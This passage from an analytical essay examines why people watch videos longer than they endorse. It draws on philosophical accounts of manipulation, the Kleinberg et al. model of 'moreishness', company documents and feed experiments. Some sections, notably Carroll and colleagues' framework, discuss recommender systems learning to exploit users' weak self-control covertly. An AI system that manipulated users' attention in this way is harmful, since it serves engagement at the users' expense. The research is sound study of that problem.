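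The mistake account has more trouble with a user who changes her mind. On Holton's view of temptation, and in the present-bias model, someone who keeps watching at 11:40 may judge at that moment that watching is best. She isn't akratic, so Noggle would have to find the mistake in her judgment. Michael Cholbi offers a way to do this by suggesting that when temptation has worn down a person's resistance, she may form faulty intentions that don't reflect her considered values.

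But someone has to decide that the 11:40 judgment is the faulty one. In Noggle's 1996 version, the relevant ideals are the influencer's own. A company that sincerely believes in revealed preference thinks that people who keep watching want to keep watching. By its own standards it isn't trying to cause a mistake, so under this version it isn't manipulating anyone. It seems wrong for a company to escape the charge because of its theory of choice. Using the user's standards avoids this result, but her standards at 11:40 differ from her standards in the morning.

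The dispute continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with commentaries by four other authors due in March 2027.

### Akrasia with and without manipulation

Whatever the right definition, akrasia and manipulation can occur together or separately:

| | The app manipulates her | Nobody manipulates her |
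|---|---|---|
| **She acts akratically** | The app sends a notification when her resolve is weakest. She thinks she should sleep, but opens it. | She looks through her old holiday photos until 1 am, thinking all the while that she should sleep. |
| **She does not** | The app falsely tells her that a friend is waiting to talk. She decides that she ought to stay up. | A friend recommends a film, and she stays up to watch it with no misgivings. |

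The user's thoughts while she watches determine only the row, because the column depends on what the app did and why. We therefore can't tell whether the app manipulated her just from knowing whether she was akratic.

Manipulation can occur without either akrasia or an outright lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers users into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. Such a user may sincerely think she should finish the series. Her reason is bad, since she can't get the hours back, but she is following her own judgment.

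Cohen describes a case in which the target is given no bad reasons. Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne would benefit if Gabby chose D. Daphne persuades her to try B, then C, then D, with a sensible argument at each step. Gabby never learns that Daphne had a plan. Cohen considers this manipulation, even though Gabby reasons well throughout and ends up with an option she was always happy to have.

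### Careless influence and the cluster concept

If Cohen is right about Gabby, the explanation can't be a fault in her thinking, and two recent accounts offer other explanations. Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which manipulators don't choose their methods for their potential to show people reasons. His best example is a politician who wins an election with sound arguments for protecting the environment, a cause she doesn't care about. The voters reason well, but she didn't choose the arguments for their potential to show voters reasons.

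Klenk's definition may cover too much. Cohen gives the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder to encourage a colleague in a difficult moment. He uses it against a related account by Moti Gorin, but it also applies to Klenk's. People don't usually choose a pat on the shoulder because it reveals reasons, yet it would be odd to call them manipulative.

Cohen's own view is that no definition will work because manipulation is a cluster concept, with features that tend to go together but no particular set of which is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ones he has in mind:

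- an intention to operate the person like a mechanism
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the person
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of these features it has and how strongly it has them. Counterexamples to a view like this are hard to find, but the view provides no clear boundary. Cohen adds that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since it includes much of the tact that makes social life bearable. If he is right, a critic who has shown that an app is manipulative still has to show that the company should change it.

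### Autoplay, the feed and the notification

Suppose for now that someone at the company understands how each feature affects the user and wants it to have that effect. The accounts then give these verdicts:

| Account | Autoplay | Feed ranked by predicted watch time | Notification at her weakest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Doubtful | Only if clips mislead her | Not if the message is true |
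| Pressure | Barely | Barely | A little |
| Playing on a weakness | Yes, if meant to exploit inertia | Yes, if meant to exploit poor self-control | Yes |
| Mistake | Yes, if it works by making her akratic | Yes, if it works by making her akratic | Yes |
| Careless influence | Yes, unless chosen for convenience | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster concept | Weak case | Fairly strong case | Very strong case |

The user can see autoplay start the next video. She also knows that the app ranks her feed, but she can't easily find out that it chose a particular clip because people like her have trouble leaving it. She can see the notification too, but not the reason for its timing.

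The company could make the notification transparent by adding a line such as "We sent this now because you usually give in around 11:40." The notification would then no longer be manipulative on the hidden-influence account, but it would still be manipulative on the mistake account if it worked by getting her to act against her judgment. The accounts also disagree about an app that secretly moves lectures up the feed at 7 pm because she learns more from them and is glad afterwards. This is manipulative on the hidden-influence account because the influence is hidden, but not on the mistake account, because it doesn't work through a mistake.

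Whether autoplay is trickery depends on how we settle a disagreement between Noggle and Cohen about cafeterias. Noggle thinks that a manager who puts salad at eye level is tricking customers, because the position of the food is irrelevant to whether they should eat it. Cohen replies that a customer with a short lunch break sensibly saves time by taking what is in front of him. Noggle's argument also applies to autoplay, because the fact that a video is already playing is no reason to watch it. Cohen's defence is weaker here, though, because a user who lets seventy minutes of videos run isn't saving time.

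In the Gul and Pesendorfer model, resisting temptation itself lowers a person's utility, so pressure can be relevant to all three features even though putting the phone down has almost no other downside. Anything that makes the next video more tempting then adds pressure, though the smell from the bakery does too.

The mistake account seems the most useful for explaining disowned engagement, because on that account manipulation depends on whether the user is acting against her own judgment. Autoplay could therefore count as manipulation on Tuesday, when she wants to sleep, but not on Saturday, when she doesn't mind staying up. It could also count as manipulation for her but not for her neighbour. A company that sets one default for everyone would then be manipulating some of its users some of the time, and its viewing records wouldn't show which users or when.

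Klenk's account is more consistent because it concerns the company's reasons for choosing a method. If the company added autoplay for people who are cooking and can't touch the screen, that counts in the company's favour. If it added autoplay only because viewing time went up in a test, then on this account the feature is manipulative even for users who love it. That judgement of the feature seems too harsh, though it does identify something wrong with how the company made its decision.

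### When nobody planned it

In practice there may be no such person at the company. The system might test many notification times, keep those that lead to the longest sessions, and settle on 11:40 for this user. If no employee knows this, has anyone manipulated her?

Most philosophers have assumed that manipulation is intentional. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite Marcia Baron's observation that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. If manipulation requires intent and technology can't have any, technology is at most a tool of human manipulators.

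But the intent may not need to be very specific. Baron herself thinks it is enough to try to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks this can be manipulation even if Joan never consciously intends it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It describes several possible views on whether this is manipulation. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. One could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or replace intent with a lack of concern, in the system or its designers, about how the influence works.

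The last of these seems to fit the notification. The company set out to lengthen sessions and didn't check how the system was doing it, which is close to Baron's combination of aim and recklessness. It is also a clear case of negligence in Klenk's sense. Rudinow's definition requires someone to attempt to play on a weakness, and nobody did. That could change if an analyst finds out why 11:40 works and the company keeps the setting, because the company would then be choosing to use her weakness.

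### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They divide the problem into four parts that researchers might be able to measure.

The first is whether the system has an incentive to influence people, meaning that doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check this by drawing a diagram of what the system's decisions affect. If a path runs from its decisions to its reward through some state of the user, it has an incentive to influence that state. Suppose a ranking model's reward is the watch time of the next clip. A path runs through the user's attention to that clip, so the model may learn to favour clickbait, but no path runs through how tired she will be in an hour. If the reward is her total watch time for the evening, a path does run through her tiredness, because keeping her up until she is too tired to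 stop could raise the total.

A system with an incentive to manipulate may not do so, since it may have too little data or training to discover how. Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that real systems have learned simple forms of manipulation in the fact that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait. They acknowledge that supply and demand may also have helped such posts spread. Rewarding a system only for the next clip isn't a complete safeguard, because companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their models. If they keep the most profitable versions, they may select for long-term effects that no single model was trained to produce.

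Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective, so intent doesn't require a mind. They cite Hal Ashton's more detailed test, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Autoplay with a fixed countdown fails this test because it makes no predictions. A scheduler that predicts how likely the user is to open a notification at each hour, and picks the most likely hour, meets all four conditions.

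By Ashton's test, the system intends for the user to open the app. It can't observe whether she thinks she should be asleep, so by the same test it doesn't intend for her to act against her better judgment. A system could therefore have intent in Ashton's sense and still lack the specific intention that some definitions of manipulation require.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking users, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say the system influenced them.

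If manipulation has to be covert, a user who knows what autoplay does to her, disapproves, and keeps watching hasn't been manipulated. She hasn't been persuaded either. Allen Wood's definition of coercion requires that she have only one acceptable option, and she could put the phone down, so she hasn't been coerced. The covertness requirement would therefore exclude much of the engagement that people most clearly disown. Noggle's account handles this user better.

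The fourth part is harm. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. If the user would otherwise have been asleep, and the notification leads her to watch a video that gives her 6 units of pleasure and 10 of tiredness, she is 4 units worse off. If she would otherwise have been scrolling through another app until the same time, the notification may not have harmed her.

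The comparison is harder for a whole feed, because "without the feed" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each could give a different answer. If years of using the feed have changed what a user approves of, researchers also can't settle the question by asking her which evening she would have preferred.

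## Can a platform that means well produce the same gap?

A company that wants the 11 pm user to be happy can still keep her watching for seventy minutes she regrets, if it infers what makes her happy from what she watches. This is a third explanation of disowned engagement. Like manipulation, it depends on a weakness in the user, but the company need not intend to exploit that weakness or even know it exists.

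Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this explanation into a mathematical model. In their opening example, a party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host, who wants him to enjoy himself, refills it. The guest may love chips and want more, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl elsewhere. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it, since few people eat more salad than they want.

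A platform has a harder job than the host because it rarely observes how much good a video does anyone, whereas a restaurant knows the nutritional content of its food. The platform also has so much content to choose from that it resembles a host who can engineer the chips so that people eat as many as possible.

### The two phases of a session

In the model, a user watches a stream of items one after another. She has a long-run self, whose preferences count as her real ones, and a momentary self that reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities describe her situation:

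- **Value (v)** is what an average item is worth to her long-run self while it still wants more.
- **The outside option (W)** is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that her long-run self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item makes her take the next one without deliberating.

The first phase of a session lasts until her long-run self has had enough. The chance of that is 1 − q after each item, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or ten items if q is 0.9. She gains v and loses W on each item, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

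In the second phase she would rather leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook her. If the last item of the first phase doesn't hook her, she leaves at once. Otherwise she watches another, which may hook her again, and so on for an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. These are worth nothing to her long-run self and still cost W each, so the phase costs her pW/(1 − p). Adding the phases together gives:

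Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her long-run self foresees all this, so she doesn't open the app if her expected utility is negative. In the second phase, though, she keeps watching without deciding to, so she isn't strictly akratic.

### The same twenty items

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, and the platform can change how moreish its feed is. The last row instead shows a feed that isn't moreish but has a longer span.

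| Feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 10/11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Not moreish, longer span | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

As the platform moves down the first three rows, sessions double in length and every test looks like a success, but the user's utility falls from 10 to 0. If the feed becomes any more moreish, she quits, and her engagement drops from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users. They prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the feed that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

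The third and fourth feeds both produce sessions of 20 items, but one is worthless to her and the other is worth 20. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. A well-meaning outsider would have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit. Without other information, the plug-in would also have to favour whatever she engages with.

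Utility stops falling at zero only because the user predicts it correctly. If she thinks p is 0.8 when it is 0.95, she opens the app expecting a utility of 6. The second phase then lasts 19 items on average, and she ends up with a utility of −9. This matters because participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

### Two ways for engagement to mislead

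A platform usually can't change one quantity without changing the others, so Kleinberg and colleagues consider a platform choosing from any range of content, and compare what maximises engagement with what maximises utility. They prove that if the two differ, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. If it isn't more moreish, its longer sessions must come from a longer span. Its value must then be lower, because otherwise it would be better for the user than the utility-maximising content, which is impossible.

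The second case requires no failure of self-control. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary of the same title, describes someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose nothing is moreish and W is 1. If she is shown clear tutorials with a value of 5 and a span of 0.5, she stays for two items and gets a utility of 8. If she is shown a confusing series with a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9, she stays for ten items and gets a utility of 5. She may endorse all the time she spent on the confusing series, because it was better than her alternative and she never saw the clear version. Ranking by engagement can therefore harm people without producing any engagement they disown.

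Moreishness isn't always bad either, because a funnier clip may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. Suppose q is still 0.9 but value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The user's utility climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as p rises to 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Up to that point, engagement and utility rise together. A platform that keeps pursuing engagement will raise p to about 0.95, where sessions last nearly 30 items and the user's utility is zero.

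Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If moreishness never exceeds a, and value always stays within b of some typical value v₀, the utility she loses is at most

2b × (session length with the best content for her) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a typical value of 2, a b of 0.05 and a best session of ten items, she would get about 10 from the best content. If a is 0.1, she loses at most 1.2 of that, which is tolerable. If a is 0.8, the limit on her loss is 9.2, which guarantees her almost nothing. A platform can't check these conditions from session lengths, because it observes neither moreishness nor value.

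The same problem affects design decisions, such as how many thumbnails to show when a video ends. More thumbnails give her long-run self a better choice, but they also make it more likely that one of them tempts her momentary self before her long-run self chooses. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. Either effect can lengthen sessions. A platform that tests for engagement will therefore tend to show more options than are best for her, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where the opposite happens.

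### What should satisfaction surveys show?

A platform could ask people how satisfied they were with a session. Surveys produce far less data than tracking, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content the platform has. They derive how satisfaction should vary with session length.

The user gives up W for each extra item and gains v only if the item falls in the first phase. If span is greater than moreishness, very long sessions are mostly ones in which she kept wanting more, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. If moreishness is greater, very long sessions are mostly ones in which she couldn't leave, so satisfaction eventually falls. If the two are equal, half of the extra items fall in each phase, and satisfaction rises with length only if v is more than twice W.

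For example, suppose that v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.9. A session is worth 2 to her if it has one item, 3.7 if it has nine, 0.7 if it has twenty and −14 if it has forty. A platform that sees satisfaction rise and then fall as sessions get longer can infer that its content is valuable but very moreish.

Even when satisfaction rises with session length, a different feed may serve the user better. In the second row of the table, where span is 0.9 and moreishness is 0.8, a 14-item session is worth 4.7 on average and a 40-item session 24.7. Yet this feed gives her only 6, when a feed that wasn't moreish would give her 10. The test shows what usually makes sessions long, but not whether a different feed would be better. To find that out, the platform also needs to check whether the changes that increase engagement reduce satisfaction, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest.

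The platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay. The user in the second row wants ten items but watches fourteen, so the difference reveals the moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this difference. It is zero for someone who never opens the app, and in the example of the funnier clips, the best feed for the user still keeps her about two items too long.

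Some behaviour is informative too, particularly whether people come back. Suppose a second user has better things to do, so her W is 1.5. Her utility is 5 with the first feed in the table and would be −1 with the second, so she leaves. The average session among remaining users rises from 10 items to 14, but the two users' total use falls from 20 to 14. A company that looks only at average session length will count this as an improvement.

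### From the model to real platforms

In the model, a mistaken inference from behaviour is enough to produce the gap, but this does not show that real platforms are making an honest mistake. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that the mistake is common. They define an inversion problem as trying to learn someone's mental state from data that record only their behaviour. Their example is a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The manufacturer earns nothing from snacks and wants only to satisfy the owner, but the pantry gradually replaces her small bags of Doritos with large ones. More data would help predict what she will eat without revealing what she wants to eat.

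They also describe an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally when the researchers asked them directly. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

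Both algorithms belonged to the same company, with the same interest in revenue, so the difference between them is some evidence that the cause was the data rather than the company's motive. But the audit concerned whose posts people see, and the same mechanism may not explain how long they stay on the platform.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, add that the profit motive can't be the only cause, because algorithms built by governments and non-profits also fall short. They point out that algorithms learn from the preferences people have when they choose, not those they have before or after. Netflix users, for instance, tend to add highbrow films to their watch lists and then stream lowbrow ones.

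### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model defines utility by the long-run self, so second-phase items count as pure loss even if the user is laughing at them. If her momentary pleasure were worth 0.5 an item, the ten extra items in the third row of the table would lower her utility by 5 instead of 10, and the feed would no longer be worthless. Whether utility should be defined this way is a separate philosophical question. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)".

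The model also makes the simplifying assumption that items come independently from a fixed pool. If each item is instead worth slightly less to the user than the last, engagement still rises with moreishness, apart from sudden drops when she decides to stop earlier. But real recommenders adapt as she watches. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who can steer the algorithm by refusing tempting items. Suppose a tempting video holds her for ten minutes and a better one for four. To make the better one more attractive to an algorithm that maximises viewing time, she has to refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time. She gives up the enjoyment of each video she refuses, so steering is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A short-sighted user ends up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that steering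 becomes much easier if the user can signal disapproval with a little effort, such as an extra click.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes a loop in which people's behaviour trains the algorithm, the algorithm determines what they see, and what they see changes their behaviour. It cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs ranked by earlier downloads. The same songs did very differently across separate groups with identical conditions, and their quality was a poor predictor of their popularity. A platform that treats popularity as preference may therefore be partly measuring the effects of its own earlier rankings.

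Video creators also respond to how the platform ranks their work. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement either by improving quality or by using easier tricks, such as making videos more moreish. When the platform ranks by engagement, users can be worse off than if it had recommended acceptable items at random, and the platform can get less engagement than if it had ranked by quality. A mistaken inference can therefore do more harm than the fixed-content model suggests.

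### Is the platform really benevolent?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform means well so that they can isolate the effect of the mistake. They accept that profit may be a large part of the problem, but argue that regulators would still need a model of users to decide which practices to restrict.

Real companies have mixed motives. YouTube explained its move from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time by saying that the change would surface videos people watch instead of abandoning. It also compared its audience with television's and said "we've got a lot of growing to do". Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) reports, under a heading about stronger engagement, that better ranking increased views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7% in the last quarter of 2025. These companies are more like a host who sells the chips. He may sincerely believe that his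 guests want more, but he has less reason to check.

Different motives can also lead to similar feeds. In a worked example in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), Instagram's most profitable policy becomes more addictive when its competitors become more addictive. A benevolent platform might also become more engaging in response, because its users would otherwise spend the time on something worse. According to *Recommendation and Temptation*, a platform should try to keep a user who would otherwise be doomscrolling, but it should show its least tempting content, or nothing, to a student who should be revising for an exam. To help both, it has to know what each would do instead.

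### When the platform finds out

A platform that learns that engagement is a misleading measure can try to correct for it. YouTube says it realised in 2011 that people often clicked on videos they didn't watch. It added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it decided that "not all watchtime is equal" and began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five count as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer. This is roughly what the host should do, but viewers still rate one video at a time rather than the whole evening.

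Internal documents from lawsuits suggest that companies knew more than this. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) lists YouTube slides from 2018 with the conclusion that limiting autoplay at night could save users sleep. Slides from 2021 included the question of how the company was measuring wellbeing, followed by the answer "we're not?" According to a TikTok document from the same year, compulsive use was "rampant" and users needed better tools to manage it. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against these companies, chose the excerpts. The companies say such documents give a misleading picture.

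In 2018, Facebook researchers proposed auditing features that might "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors", including autoplay and endless scrolling. Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* that a related document listed lost engagement as a possible trade-off, and that the company never carried out the audit. Meta told Duffy that its other research on the subject had led to changes such as parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that in September 2021 Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching harms to users' mental health.

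A platform that knows only that engagement and endorsement sometimes diverge may still be merely mistaken, because it can be wrong about which videos and users are affected. That error is harder to excuse once a survey could reduce it.

If a company finds that autoplay at night keeps people up against their wishes, and leaves it on because sessions would otherwise be shorter, it is knowingly profiting from their weakness. Mistaken inference no longer explains that part of the gap. Klenk's idea of careless influence might have applied even before the company knew. If the company has a better reason for keeping autoplay, such as that most viewers like it and can easily turn it off, then it is weighing some users' interests against others'. That may be a bad decision, but it isn't a mistake about what people want.

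A company might also cancel a study because it fears the answer. It would then have chosen its ignorance and couldn't use it as an excuse. The Facebook documents that Duffy describes don't show that such fear is why the audit never happened, since companies drop research proposals for many reasons.

Knowledge may also stay in one part of a company. A researcher who writes a slide about sleep may have no control over the ranking model. Until someone changes its objective, the model will keep counting another hour of watching as a success.

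## What happens to the gap when the system changes and the users stay the same?

Researchers can measure how much a system contributes to disowned engagement by randomly giving similar people different systems. If a coin toss decides who gets autoplay, the two groups should have about the same self-control, working hours and taste in videos. Any difference in disowned engagement that is too big to be chance must then come from autoplay. The *Digital Addiction* experiment instead helped people control themselves while the apps stayed the same.

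The users' weak self-control may still be part of the cause, but a randomised comparison can show that the same people would disown less of their time if they used a different app.

For that, researchers need to know what people endorse, and most record only how long they stay. Suppose the 11 pm user endorses 40 of her seventy minutes, and researchers test two changes on people like her, with these invented results:

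| | Endorsed | Disowned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual app | 40 min | 30 min | 70 min |
| Autoplay off | 40 min | 10 min | 50 min |
| Duller videos | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min |

Turning off autoplay and showing her duller videos each shorten her session by 20 minutes, but only turning off autoplay narrows the gap. With the duller videos, she still stays half an hour too long and loses 20 minutes she was happy with.

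A system can lengthen a session in at least three ways. It can offer videos that almost anyone would rather watch. It can make it easier to keep watching when a video ends, as autoplay does. Or it can learn what a particular user is susceptible to, such as videos she finds hard to leave when she is tired, and show her more of it. A new feed often changes several of these at once, so interpreting a study requires knowing exactly what the researchers varied.

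### Taking away the personalised feed

The best-known early experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report moving some consenting users from the platforms' ranked feeds to chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. But they also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. We can't tell from the drop in time alone whether they had escaped posts they couldn't resist or were bored by posts they didn't care about.

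A chronological feed still depends on whom the user follows. An experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) removed personalization more thoroughly, on an Indian app similar to TikTok. For about 2 million users, the app replaced the preferences it had learned from their behaviour with random values close to the average. About 6 million others kept their usual feeds, and neither group knew about the experiment. Over a month, time on the app fell by 35%, from nearly seven hours to about four and a half, and the number of toxic posts people viewed fell by 27%.

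Kalra takes the lost time as a sign that users value personalisation, because it saves them from searching for posts they like. That probably explains much of the drop, since most people would get bored with a feed that wasn't tailored to them. But this is the revealed-preference inference again, and time would also fall if the old feed had been good at keeping people on the app when they wanted to leave. The experiment removed selection for taste and selection for susceptibility together. Kalra's surveys asked about politics and how people spent their time elsewhere, so we can't tell from them whether people were glad to be using the app less.

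The people who had previously seen the most toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds and reported spending more time on other platforms. So even if they had disowned some of the time they gave up, they may also have disowned some of the time they spent elsewhere.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In summer 2023 they paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, among chronological-feed users who switched to the algorithm. It fell by only 0.06 standard deviations among algorithmic-feed users who switched to the chronological feed, a drop that could be due to chance.

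One reason for the weaker effect may be that the algorithm still influences what people see after they switch it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that it led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off. Their chronological feeds therefore still included accounts the algorithm had suggested. If so, experiments that switch the algorithm off will understate what it has done. For engagement, though, the two estimates are imprecise enough that they may not differ. The people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were also an unusual minority (24%), who may have reacted differently for other reasons.

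Neither switch had a significant effect on people's satisfaction with their lives. Life satisfaction was the experiment's closest measure of endorsement, but it is a rough one, because someone could be pleased to have got twenty minutes of her evening back and still rate her life as a whole the same.

### Making it harder to carry on

Autoplay experiments come closest to isolating friction, because viewers can watch exactly the same things with autoplay on or off. With it off, they have to press a button to start the next episode. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular American viewers to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days.

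People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group, after adjusting for viewing in the previous six months. Their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. These are large effects for people who had been averaging about 50 minutes a day. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes is the difference between a small rise and a larger one. With only 38 people in each group, the true effect could be quite different.

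Like the pause in *One Sec*, having to start the next episode manually is a small obstacle that shouldn't stop people who really want to carry on. But some participants may not have been watching. Some mentioned using Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, and the viewing logs count episodes that play while the viewer is asleep. Turning off autoplay would remove that time from the logs without changing anything the viewer did.

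The researchers also asked participants about their viewing, though not about particular evenings. Before the study, 84% agreed that they watched a reasonable amount and 95% felt in control of their time on Netflix, which suggests that there was little disowned viewing to remove. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, even though they all had autoplay on. After going without autoplay, about half of the treatment group planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. One person in the group said, "It made me more conscientious of how many episodes I was watching".

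Autoplay had probably led the third who kept it off to watch more than they wanted to. The half who wanted it back mostly mentioned convenience, such as not having to get up to find the remote. They may have been happy to watch more in exchange, but nobody had told them that autoplay added about 21 minutes a day. The study had also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off before it began, so it left out the people most likely to object to it.

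On short-video apps, the user usually swipes to the next clip, so there is no countdown to remove. Researchers have added friction instead. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) followed 104 people for a week as they used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, an app did one of three things at random: show a pop-up suggesting a break, make the screen gradually harder to see, or make the phone vibrate more and more. Each person got different interruptions on different occasions, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.

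People stopped scrolling soonest after the pop-up, but if they didn't stop straight away, their opinion of it soon fell. Their opinion of the fading screen took longer to fall. The researchers measured opinion by combining questions about satisfaction, agency, usefulness, irritation at being controlled, and whether the interruption fitted the person's goals. They conclude that the interruptions that end scrolling fastest can be frustrating, while more acceptable ones may take longer to work. The type of interruption made little difference for people with low impulsivity, but highly impulsive people responded best to the pop-up.

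The experiment compares only kinds of friction, so it can't show how much longer people would have scrolled without interruption. The ratings also mostly concern the interruption, and someone can resent a pop-up but later be glad she stopped.

In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), an earlier week-long study, Meinhardt and colleagues found that sleepy people were more likely to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. We would expect this of the 11 pm user if she agrees that she should stop and then doesn't. However, the researchers admitted only people who felt regret while scrolling (316 of the 460 who registered), and just 72 completed the study. The findings therefore apply to people who already disown some of their use, and don't show how common such people are.

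### Changing what there is to watch

More attractive content can lengthen sessions without autoplay or any knowledge of the user. *Every Article Deserves a Video* (2026) describes a ten-day test that the video company Dailymotion ran on publishers' web pages. Tens of millions of visitors saw a random video beside the article they were reading, and tens of millions of others saw one that matched the article's subject. The analysis covered only pages where visitors had to press play, and it found that the matched videos increased watch time.

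Because the match depended on the article and not on the visitor's history, this experiment isolates the effect of more attractive content about as well as any has. The paper describes the result as an improvement in the quality of what people consumed, but its measures were total watch time and the length of each viewing. That description is hard to dispute in this case, since someone reading about volcanoes probably does prefer a video about volcanoes to a random one.

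*WatchLens* (2026) describes a user study that is closer to the 11 pm user's situation. The researchers kept the home feed, interface and pool of videos the same and varied only the rule for recommending the next video. A rule that favoured similar videos produced longer sessions and more watch time. Since the home feed was the same, the difference arose after people started watching. But the similar videos may have been more worthwhile or just harder to stop watching.

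Experiments with toxic posts address this ambiguity more directly, because a post can attract people's attention without their liking it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group, the extension also hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks, which removed about 7% of what they would otherwise have seen. The researchers did not tell this group when the hiding started.

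These people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9.2% less) and saw fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. Hiding toxic posts therefore moved engagement to other sites at least as much as it reduced engagement.

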